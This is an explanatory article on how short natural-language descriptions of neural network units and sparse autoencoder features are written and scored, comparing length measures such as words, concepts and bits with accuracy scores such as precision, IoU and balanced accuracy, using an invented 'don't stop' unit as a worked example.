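# Short and Detailed Descriptions of Neural Network Units: Conciseness and Accuracy

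## What a unit description is and how it is tested

A neural network consists of many small units, each of which computes a number from the network's input. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside networks, including which inputs each unit responds to. They often describe a unit with a phrase, such as "days of the week" or "color-related words". People want these descriptions to be short enough to take in at a glance and accurate enough to rely on, but it is often hard to achieve both.

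### Units and activations

A unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for each input or for each position in the input. The simplest unit is one neuron. In networks that process images, a unit is often a channel, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function from the network's input to one number. This definition includes a weighted sum of neurons but excludes an attention head, a larger component of language models. In a language model, a unit has a separate activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

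A unit's activation varies by degree, but most descriptions treat the unit as on or off. Researchers therefore choose a threshold and say that the unit fires when its activation is above it. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses a threshold of zero for a language network whose neurons never output negative numbers. For an image network, it sets a separate threshold for each neuron so that the neuron fires on only 0.5% of pixels. A higher threshold can make the same neuron look more selective.

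Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite one layer's activations as a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. An SAE feature outputs one number per token, as a neuron does, so it counts as a unit and can be described by the same methods.

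Looking inside a language model might reveal whether it relies on a biased rule of thumb or engages in deception, which its outputs may not show. OpenAI gave this reason for labelling units in its 2023 summary of the project that set the pattern for this work. People used to inspect units by hand, but that quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 XL, a small model by later standards, has 307,200 neurons of the kind in question, and SAEs for larger models have millions of features. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, write that labels could be used to assess safety, detect bias and edit models, provided that the labels are true. *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats natural-language descriptions of neurons and SAE features as a primary way to understand these models.

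### How a description gets written and tested

Most later work follows the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind OpenAI's summary. The procedure uses language models in three roles. The subject (GPT-2 XL) is the model whose neurons need labels, the explainer (GPT-4) writes a description, and the scorer (also GPT-4) uses that description. The steps for each neuron are as follows.

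1. Run a large body of text through the subject and record the neuron's activation at every token. By the account of Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, this meant 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, from which the researchers kept the five with the highest activations.
2. Show those excerpts to the explainer, with the activation written next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
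3. Give the description to the scorer, without the excerpts, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token of texts that played no part in step 2.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

(The counts in step 1 differ between accounts: Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, give 50,000 texts and the top 20.)

Step 3 makes a plausible description testable. The scorer's only information about this particular neuron is the description, so it cannot use any detail that the explainer was shown but left out. For each token, OpenAI's released code, *neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*, stores the scorer's probabilities for different values on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10 and takes the average. For example, a 10% chance of 0, a 70% chance of 1 and a 20% chance of 2 give an average of 1.1.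 In step 4, the code computes the correlation between these averages and the true activations over all the test texts pooled together. This correlation is the simulation score. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Because correlation ignores scale, the scorer's 0 to 10 scale does not need to match the neuron's own range.

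OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had a score of at least 0.8. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with a cheaper model as scorer, GPT-4's descriptions averaged about 0.12. A low score can mean that the unit has no simple pattern, that the explainer missed one, or that the scorer made poor use of a good description. OpenAI found that human writers did better than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them. So the explainer caused at least some of the low scores.

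The format of the excerpts also affects the quality of descriptions, at least for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959 and raised the average score of descriptions written by GPT-3.5 from 0.17 to 0.21. It made no significant difference when GPT-4 was the explainer.

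A short description usually states which inputs make a unit fire, which is separate from how the unit affects the network's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might help the network capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the description "full stops" would fit either way. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that pushes a model towards words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Tests exist for descriptions of effects, but the scores below measure how well a description fits the inputs.

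### An example unit

One neuron that Bills and colleagues (2023) examined fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later reported. The 2023 paper credits Leo Gao, a member of the team, with discovering this neuron and with first noticing that the descriptions were too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) still reports that automatic descriptions of SAE features tend to be overly broad.

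Invented numbers can illustrate what "too broad" means. Suppose the word "stop" occurs 100 times in 100,000 tokens of text, 10 of those occurrences follow "don't" or "can't", and the unit fires only on those 10.

Huang and colleagues treat a description as a claim that the unit fires on all the inputs that fit it and only on those. (Which inputs fit is not always obvious. They have to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003.) A claim of that form can fail in two ways, and each failure has its own measure. Write D for the set of inputs that fit the description, F for the set on which the unit fires, and |D| for the number of inputs in D. Then:

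- precision = |D ∩ F| / |D|, the share of fitting inputs on which the unit fires;
- recall = |D ∩ F| / |F|, the share of firing inputs that fit the description;
- IoU, or intersection over union, = |D ∩ F| / |D ∪ F|, the inputs that both fit and fire, divided by the inputs that do either.

A description that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. IoU suffers from both. Dividing through by |D ∩ F| gives 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1, from which it follows that IoU can never be higher than the lower of the other two. For the invented counts, with a further supposition that 6 of the 10 firings follow "don't" and 4 follow "can't", the figures are these:

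| Description | Tokens that fit | Of those, tokens on which the unit fires | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Short descriptions tend to be broad and long ones narrow, but descriptions of the same length can differ in breadth and accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy neuron that fires on pictures of pets, with six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Of three one-word descriptions, "animal" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5, "dog" has perfect precision and a recall of 0.67, and "pet" is right on all six pictures. Length limits how much a description can specify, but one well-chosen word can specify as much as several badly chosen ones.

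### Detection and fuzzing

Computing precision and recall for an English description requires deciding which texts fit it, and at scale a language model again makes that decision. Two tests that are easier for the scorer than simulation have become common for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no question is the right one for these features anyway, because a feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of texts, so most of what there is to predict is whether it activates at all.

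In detection, the scorer reads the description and a few texts, and predicts for each text whether the unit fires anywhere in it. EleutherAI, the research group that built the tools, described its version in July 2024. For each feature, it took five firing texts from each tenth of the activation distribution, fifty in all, and added twenty random texts on which the feature does not fire. It showed the scorer a mix of these texts, five at a time. Plain accuracy is misleading when the groups are this unequal, because a scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 50 of the 70 texts, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on firing and non-firing texts. A scorer that always answers "yes" gets 100% on one group and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing would get on average.

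Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The tester marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens where the unit fires. For the "stop" unit, the mark is correct in "I can't **stop** laughing" and wrong in "I can't stop **laughing**". EleutherAI made its wrong examples by marking random tokens in texts where the feature fires. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects unit descriptions, uses a version called *eleuther_fuzz*, which marks random tokens in texts where the feature does not fire. The tester's choice of examples can determine whether a bad description passes.

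The two tests catch different mistakes. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. "The word stop" is such a description. Both tests also take far less compute than simulation. In EleutherAI's measurements, scoring five examples took a prompt of about 24,000 tokens for simulation and fewer than 800 for detection or fuzzing. The average of the two balanced accuracies had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the tests measure something related to what simulation measures, but not identical.

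### Three things that go by the name of conciseness

In the most obvious sense, a concise description is one with few words. OpenAI asked for short descriptions, and in EleutherAI's tests the explainer's answers averaged about 30 tokens. Not all of those tokens necessarily carry information. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a page for an adapted version of OpenAI's method, gives one unit the label "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses". Shortening this twelve-word label to "small and medium-sized businesses" would lose little.

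Other researchers measure length by counting concepts. Mu and Andreas describe units with logical formulas instead of English phrases, using a fixed list of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. One of their image neurons gets the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which contains three concepts. The researcher sets a limit, N, on the formula's length before searching for the best one. The "stop" unit would also need three concepts: the word is "stop" AND (the word before is "don't" OR the word before is "can't"). Dropping "can't" would lower both the count and recall, whereas cutting padding from an English label doesn't change the count.

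The number of explanations for a whole network also matters. *Less is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) starts from a method that produces one heat map per neuron, showing which part of a picture affected that neuron. Each map is fairly easy to read, but a mid-sized image network yields around 8,000 of them for a single picture, which is too many for anyone to take in. The paper reduces the number of maps to ten. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which explains the behaviour of image models as a whole, counts the concepts in one explanation separately from the explanations needed to cover a set of images.

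A change can make descriptions more concise by one measure and less concise by another. For example, splitting "stop after don't or can't" into "stop after don't" and "stop after can't" makes each description shorter but leaves two to read instead of one.

Whether an added word, concept or explanation is worth including depends on how much more of the unit's behaviour it gets right and on what the reader wants the description for, since every addition takes time to read and may be wrong. For the "stop" unit, changing "the word stop" to "stop after don't or can't" adds two words and raises precision from 0.1 to 1.0 with no loss of recall. That addition is easy to judge only because the rule and the counts were invented. With a real unit, nobody has the true rule to compare against, and a qualifier that removes false matches may also remove true ones. OpenAI also cautioned that some neurons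 may do things no short description can capture.

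## How the length of a description is measured

Researchers can measure the length of a description in words, concepts, weighted terms or bits. Which of two descriptions is shorter sometimes depends on the measure, and an uninformative description can score well on any of them.

### Words and tokens

A word count is easy to compute and roughly tracks reading time. Researchers usually try to control it by giving the explainer a word limit, which the explainer may not follow. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set three limits for the same 2,240 SAE features. The descriptions averaged 23 words with a limit of 15, 29 words with a limit of 30, and 35 words with a limit of 60. Quadrupling the limit made the descriptions only about 50% longer, so a study that reports only its word limits can overstate how much its descriptions differed in length.

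Counting tokens instead of words makes sense for anyone who pays for a language model by the token. But the count then depends on the model, because each model splits rare words into pieces differently.

Neither count measures how much a description specifies. Zhang and Wang also scored descriptions by how well a judge model could use them to rank texts by activation. Among the features with the largest share of total activation, the high-scoring descriptions had an average score of 0.83 and an average length of 22.3 words, while the low-scoring ones averaged 0.43 and 23.9 words.

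A brief description has few words, a simple one is easy to understand, and a general one fits many inputs. These properties are easy to confuse because a description such as "animals" has all three. "Leporid" is just as brief, but most readers would have to look it up. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, took some of their concepts from the category names of an image collection, including "leporid", a category that contains rabbits. They suspect that such names lowered their scores because the scorer could hardly interpret them from the name alone. "Rabbits and hares" covers the same animals and is simpler, even though it is longer. A longer description can also be just as general. For example, "any animal, wild or tame, young or old" has eight words and fits the same inputs as "animals".

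A word limit on its own favours labels that fit almost everything. The label "things", for example, is one word long and fits almost any text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating descriptions of SAE features, includes a prompt instructing a judge model to be cautious with vague labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words" when it filters features by quality.

### Concepts in a formula

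A count of concepts excludes padding, but in Mu and Andreas's formulas it also excludes the operators AND, OR and NOT. "NOT blue" therefore counts the same as "blue", although almost everything in a typical picture is not blue.

Formulas of different lengths can fit exactly the same inputs. For the invented "stop" unit, "stop AND (don't before OR can't before)" has three concepts, while the equivalent "(stop AND don't before) OR (stop AND can't before)" has four because it repeats "stop". To compare two units fairly, a researcher would need the shortest formula for each.

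The length of even the shortest formula depends on the vocabulary. For image neurons, Mu and Andreas used a list of 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. One neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things have little related meaning but look alike in one respect, and Mu and Andreas concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. If their list had included vertical rails, one concept might have replaced the three.

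Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 28 of them detect a visual pattern that the formula can express only by combining concepts with no obvious connection. They judged another 40 to be polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron can also get a formula with three unrelated concepts and two ORs, so you can't tell from its length whether a unit does several things or one thing that the list of concepts has no name for. Mu and Andreas sorted the neurons by looking at pictures. They had no labels for vertical rails, for example, so they could not calculate how well that description fits.

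A researcher can shorten formulas by adding to the vocabulary. For their language network, Mu and Andreas added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which takes a word and stands for the five words closest to it in a standard table of word similarities. A single term then replaces five words and four ORs, but a reader has to look up which five words it covers. At the extreme, the vocabulary could include the entry "whatever neuron 483 fires on". Neuron 483 would then have a perfectly accurate description of length one, but a reader would learn nothing about the neuron from it.

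### Terms in a weighted sum

Formulas treat a unit as on or off. Oikarinen and Weng instead predict how strongly an image neuron fires, by adding up concepts with weights. For a picture x, the prediction is

w1 × P(c1 | x) + w2 × P(c2 | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the estimated probability that concept c is present in x. The description of one neuron begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". Its length is the number of terms, up to a maximum of ten. The search for terms ends sooner if the next concept would improve the prediction by less than a chosen tolerance, so a higher tolerance gives shorter and less complete descriptions.

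This measure gives any ordinary phrase a length of one, however many words it contains. It also does not count the weights, although they carry information that a reader has to take in.

A second way to measure the length of a sum is to add up the absolute sizes of its weights. Oikarinen and Weng use this total in the first stage of their search because it is much easier to minimise than the number of terms. The two measures can disagree. Two terms with a weight of 3 each total 6, while five terms with a weight of 0.5 each total 2.5. Penalising the total did not reliably bring the number of terms down to around five, so the search has a second stage that adds concepts one at a time.

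The number of terms is also a poor measure of how hard they are to combine. Oikarinen and Weng criticise an earlier method that divides a neuron's activation range into five bands and gives each band its own formula. The resulting description uses 15 concepts per neuron, which they say "interact in complicated ways". They believe a weighted sum can be about as complete and much less complex. That seems plausible, since each term in a sum contributes separately, but counting terms can't show whether readers find the sum simpler.

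### Bits and the two-part cost

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Measuring in bits puts a description's words, operators, weights and errors on the same scale. The usual way to do this is the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It is based on the observation that any regularity in data can be used to shorten the data's description.

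Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. Another comes from tossing a coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. A third looks random but has four times as many zeros as ones, so it can be compressed to about 7,200 bits. A unit's behaviour can be written in the same form, with a 1 for each token on which it fires and a 0 for every other token.

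The simplest version of MDL splits the cost into two parts:

total cost = L(description) + L(behaviour given description)

Minimum description length (MDL) adds the number of bits needed to state a description to the number needed to correct its mistakes, so that someone who has the input text could work out exactly where the unit fires. Under MDL, the best description is the one with the lowest total. The description "things" takes few bits to state but many to correct, while a list of every firing needs no corrections but takes many bits to state.

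If a description gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, the second part is −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this definition for models with numerical parameters, and notes that the precision of the parameters affects the trade-off. For example, a weight between 0 and 10 takes about 10 bits with two decimal places, but about 3 bits as a whole number. The second decimal place is worth keeping only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds to the description.

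Kolmogorov complexity is the most general measure of this kind. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Changing from one general-purpose programming language to another alters this length by at most a constant, however long the data are. Grünwald gives two reasons why researchers can't use it directly. First, no program can find the shortest program for every set of data. Second, the constant matters when there is little data. It can be as large as the length of a program that translates one language into the other, which is far more than the few dozen bits involved in a typical unit description.

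Practical MDL therefore uses a more limited language, in which a computer can calculate the length of the shortest description. But some regularities have no short description in the limited language, as with vertical rails in the concept list of Mu and Andreas.

### The "stop" unit in bits

The invented unit fires on 10 of the 100 occurrences of "stop" in a text of 100,000 tokens. How many bits does it take to correct the description "stop"?

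Someone who has the text and this description still needs to know which 10 of the 100 occurrences make the unit fire. The number of ways to choose 10 occurrences from 100, written C(100, 10), is about 17 trillion, so specifying one of them takes log2 C(100, 10), or about 44 bits. The longer description, "stop after don't or can't", needs no corrections, so its total length is shorter if its extra words take fewer than 44 bits.

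A description may also miss some firings. With D again for the tokens that fit, F for those that fire, and T for the total number of tokens, the general formula is

L(behaviour given description) = log2 C(|D|, |D ∩ F|) + log2 C(T − |D|, |F| − |D ∩ F|)

The first term is for locating firings among the tokens that fit, and the second is for locating the missed firings among all the other tokens. The formula assumes that the number of firings in each group is already known, and stating those numbers would take additional bits. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, use counts of this kind to find combinations of words that are typical of a model's errors. They found, for example, that a model that answers questions about pictures often fails when the question contains "how" and "many".

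The number of bits needed for the words themselves depends on the code, which is the agreed way of turning a description into bits. One of the text collections that Hedderich and colleagues used has about 23,000 different words. If every word gets a codeword of the same length, each word takes log2 23,000, or 14.5 bits. The four extra words in "stop after don't or can't" then take 58 bits, which is more than the 44 they save, so "stop" alone gives a shorter total.

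A code designed for this kind of description gives the opposite result. Suppose every description has one slot for the word itself and another for the words that may come before it. "After" and "or" are then part of the form and need no bits. Choosing the pair "don't" and "can't" from 23,000 words takes log2 C(23,000, 2), or 28 bits, so the longer description has the lower total. Adding a few more bits to encode the number of words in each slot would not change this. The table gives the totals under both codes.

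| Description | Bits for corrections | Total, coding every word | Total, coding only the slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| "stop" | 44 | 58 | 58 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 62 | 105 | 91 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 0 | 72 | 42 |

The third row shows that bits and IoU can rank descriptions differently. "Stop after don't" has a much higher IoU than "stop", but it takes more bits to correct. It misses the 4 firings after "can't", which could be anywhere in the other 99,994 tokens, whereas "stop" narrows the possible locations to 100.

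The amount of data matters as much as the code. With ten times as much text, "stop" would occur 1,000 times and the unit would fire on 100 of those, so the corrections to "stop" would take log2 C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits. The extra words would still take 58 or 28 bits, depending on the code, so the longer description would give a much smaller total under either code. Even with the 58-bit code, the two totals are equal at about 130 occurrences of "stop".

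If the unit fires on only one of the 100 occurrences, identifying that occurrence takes log2 100, or 6.6 bits. Naming even one extra word takes more bits than that under either code. This is sensible, because whatever word came before that single "stop" would look like a perfect qualifier, and one firing is poor evidence that the word matters.

The best length for a unit's description depends on how much data the researcher has and which code they use. A researcher with a few dozen excerpts and another with millions of tokens could correctly choose different descriptions for the same unit. They could also disagree because they use different codes, and Grünwald warns that the choice of code for the first part can make the procedure arbitrary. Similar choices affect bit counts for SAEs. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) shows that naming active features in blocks takes fewer bits than naming them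 one by one. A bit count means little unless the researcher states the code, preferably before comparing any descriptions.

### Conciseness and other kinds of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use philosophy of science to ask what makes one explanation of a neural network better than another. They look for "virtues", by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Simplicity is one of the virtues they consider most important, and they divide it into three:

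- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is the description length of the explanation in bits, given some background theory.
- Complexity, or K-complexity, is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation.

Lower values are better for all of these, including conciseness, so an explanation with a high value for "conciseness" is a long one.

Counting the concepts in a formula is a measure of parsimony. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider parsimony hard to define because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and because a very complicated entity counts the same as a very simple one. For example, "whatever neuron 483 fires on" can count as one concept, however complicated the set of inputs that activate the neuron.

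Conciseness and K-complexity can differ when a description follows a pattern. Suppose a unit fires on every even number up to 1,000, and someone describes it by listing all 500 numbers. The list takes thousands of bits in an ordinary code for text, so it is not concise. But its K-complexity is low, because a very short program can print it. A reader would prefer the phrase "even numbers up to 1,000", which is concise and also has low K-complexity.

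Conciseness in this sense corresponds only to the first part of the two-part cost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat fit to the data as a separate virtue, accuracy, which they define as the probability of the observed data given the explanation. The two come together in their definition of an explanation that is "hard to vary". Such an explanation is at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

where "complexity" can be any chosen measure of complexity. With description length as that measure, this is the two-part cost with the sign reversed, so a local maximum here is a description whose total cost no small edit can reduce. Under the code with slots, "stop" fails the test, because adding "don't" and "can't" lowers the total from 58 bits to 42.

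They also distinguish generality from simplicity. In their example, "objects fall when dropped" rules out much less than the statement that objects accelerate towards the Earth at 9.8 metres per second squared. They use "precision" to mean how much an explanation narrows down what could happen, which is different from the share of inputs fitting a description on which a unit fires.

### What a bit count cannot capture about a reader

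People who read a description usually see only the first part of the two-part message. Under MDL, "stop" plus 44 bits of corrections is a complete account of the unit, but someone who sees only the label will wrongly expect the unit to fire on the other 90 occurrences.

Counting bits also gives equal weight to mistakes that may not matter equally to a reader. If a unit sometimes fires on requests for help with a crime, failing to predict a firing on such a request adds as many bits as failing to predict one on a comma. A safety researcher would want the description to cover the requests, even if the extra words increased the total number of bits.

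A reader's knowledge matters too. In a code that gives every word the same number of bits, "leporid" and "rabbit" are equally long. A code with shorter codewords for common words would make "leporid" longer, even for zoologists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly account for the reader's knowledge by measuring description length relative to a background theory. In principle, the background could be whatever a particular reader knows, though nobody can write that down in full for a real person.

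Heavily compressed descriptions can also be slow to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest "local decodability" as a possible further virtue, meaning that a person can retrieve one part of an explanation without working through the rest. A large set of labels can be shortened by defining units in terms of each other. For example, one label might be "like unit 12, but only after a comma", while the label for unit 12 refers to unit 7. The whole set then takes fewer bits, but a reader has to look up several labels to understand one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that conciseness trades off against the number of look-ups, and that the exact limits of this trade-off are unknown.

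Finally, the bits may not describe what a reader wants to know. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises this problem for a method that looks for short descriptions of the parameters a network uses on each input. The paper treats the length in parameters as only a stand-in, because researchers ultimately want a short description of the network's computation. Similarly, the 42 bits for "stop after don't or can't" describe where a single unit fires. Explaining what the network does next would require a different description, with its own length.

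## What accuracy means, and which scores notice a description that is too broad

A longer description is worth its extra words only if it is more accurate. How much more accurate it appears depends on the score and on which examples the tester picks. These choices can make a large difference, as with the invented "stop" unit, which fires on 10 of the 100 occurrences of "stop" in 100,000 tokens.

### The "stop" unit under balanced accuracy

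Suppose a tester checks "the word stop" on the firing tokens and on non-firing tokens drawn at random. The description fits all 10 firing tokens. Of the 99,990 non-firing tokens, 90 are other occurrences of "stop", so the description wrongly fits 0.09% of them. Its balanced accuracy is the mean of 100% and 99.91%, or about 0.9995. The longer description, "stop after don't or can't", gets 1.0. The added words raise precision from 0.1 to 1.0 but balanced accuracy by less than 0.0005.

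A test of ordinary size would probably miss even that. With 50 random non-firing tokens, there is a 96% chance that none is a "stop", in which case both descriptions get a perfect score.

If the tester uses other occurrences of "stop" as the non-firing examples (the negatives), the short description fits all of them and its balanced accuracy drops to 0.5, the same as guessing. The longer one stays at 1.0. But with these negatives, "any token" also scores 0.5, even though it is a much worse description than "stop".

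| Description | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, other "stop"s as negatives | IoU over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| any token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| "stop" | 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With random negatives, "stop after don't" scores well below "stop", although its IoU is six times as high, because balanced accuracy penalizes a lost firing far more than a false match. Each lost firing lowers the success rate on firing tokens by 1/10, while each false match removed raises the success rate on non-firing tokens by only 1/99,990. A qualifier therefore raises the score only if it removes more than 9,999 false matches for every firing it loses, and "stop" has only 90. Removing all 90 while losing one firing would raise IoU from 0.1 to 0.9 but lower balanced accuracy from 0.9995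 to 0.95.

With random negatives, the score rises steeply when added words raise recall by including an alternative ("or after can't"), but it barely changes when they raise precision by narrowing the context ("only after don't"). A study that uses this score could therefore find that longer descriptions help when they list more things but not when they are more specific, whatever the units are like.

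### Why rare units are the hardest case

Let p be the firing rate, meaning the share of all tokens on which the unit fires. Let R be recall, and let φ be the false-positive rate, the share of non-firing tokens that fit the description. Then a share pR of all tokens both fits and fires, and a share (1 − p)φ fits without firing, so

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)φ)

For "stop", p is 0.0001, R is 1 and φ is 0.0009, so precision is 0.1. Balanced accuracy is (R + 1 − φ)/2, which does not depend on p, so two descriptions can have the same balanced accuracy but very different precision if their units fire at different rates. The table assumes a description with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1%.

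| How often the unit fires | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 10 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

Gao and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, while training SAEs with up to 16 million features. They objected that the simulation score "disproportionately depends on recall", and used the "don't stop" neuron as their example. They warned that the failure gets worse as SAEs grow, because the features become rarer and more specific. This follows from the formula, since precision falls as p falls when R and φ are fixed.

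Measuring precision directly was too expensive with GPT-4 as the scorer. For a unit that fires on 1 token in 10,000, a description with perfect recall needs a false-positive rate below about 1 in 90,000 to reach a precision of 0.9. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a tester would have to check about 270,000 random non-firing tokens and find no false matches.

Gao and colleagues instead used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a feature with short token patterns. For each of up to 16 firing examples, it cuts text from the front until it has the shortest ending that still makes the feature fire at half strength or more. It then tests which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. For the "stop" unit, it would keep "don't stop", since "stop" alone does not make the unit fire. Running these patterns takes little compute, so Gao and colleagues could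 measure both precision and recall. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had 0.06 and 0.05. The method can express only very simple patterns, so a low score may reflect that limit.

Having a language model judge every token would not fully solve the problem, even if it cost nothing. If the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of tokens, a perfect description of a rare unit gets a measured precision of about 0.01, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. Both the short and the long description would then look useless, so the scores would not show the difference between them.

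### Which scores pass a test with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests of the scores. Both start from a unit and the concept that describes it best. The missing labels test removes the concept's label from a random half of the inputs that fit it, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The team counted how often each of 18 scores fell by more than 0.001, on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to do so for more than 90% of units in every test. Selected results for the real units are below.

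| Score | Units on which it falls, missing labels | Units on which it falls, extra labels | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Correlation, half the test from top activations | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
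| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks descriptions of a unit in the same order as IoU. AUROC is the probability that a random firing input gets a higher rating than a random non-firing one. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. Cosine similarity also passed, but the researchers have doubts about it because it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

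Balanced accuracy fails for the reason already seen in the "stop" unit. For a perfect description, removing half the labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25 at any firing rate. Doubling the labels lowers it by p/(2(1 − p)), which is 0.06 for a unit that fires on a tenth of inputs and 0.00005 for one that fires on 1 in 10,000. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in all cases. This matches the simulations, where every score except recall passed the extra labels test on units that fire on more than 10% of inputs. So a score can work well on units that fire often, such as many image neurons, and fail on SAE features.

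Plain accuracy is even worse. On the "stop" unit, a description that matches no tokens has an accuracy of 99.99%, higher than the 99.91% for "the word stop".

The two rows for correlation use the same formula on different samples. In the version that fails, half of the test inputs come from the 0.2% with the highest activations and the other half are random. OpenAI's simulation score was built on a similar mixture. The correlation between "is the word stop" and the firing of the "stop" unit is 0.32 over all tokens, but nearly 1 on a sample in which half the tokens are firings and half are random. IoU has the same weakness, and would be about 0.999 for "the word stop" on that sample. A study can therefore miss overbroad descriptions even with a score that passes, if it computes the score on a balanced sample without correcting for the real firing rate.

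The sample also matters when the wrong descriptions are not just broader versions of the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation reached 0.88 on the full data but 0.66 when half the sample came from top activations. Balanced accuracy reached 0.80, just below F1 and IoU at 0.81. Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable score for rejecting a description of the wrong thing, even though it is poor for deciding whether the right description needs a qualifier.

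Small balanced tests remain in use. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores each SAE feature on four contexts of 128 tokens where the feature is active and four where it is not, and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. This is an improvement on a plain average, because a description that accepts everything scores zero instead of 0.5. But the score still doesn't account for precision. If the inactive contexts were random text, "the word stop" would get a perfect score about 63% of the time, because that is how often none of the four would contain the word.

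### "Contains the letter"

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real units that compares broad and narrow descriptions under both kinds of sample. The experiment used SAE features chosen to represent the first letter of a token. There were 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter, from 36 SAEs and 26 letters. The feature chosen for each pair was the one that fires on the fewest tokens among the features that cover the letter.

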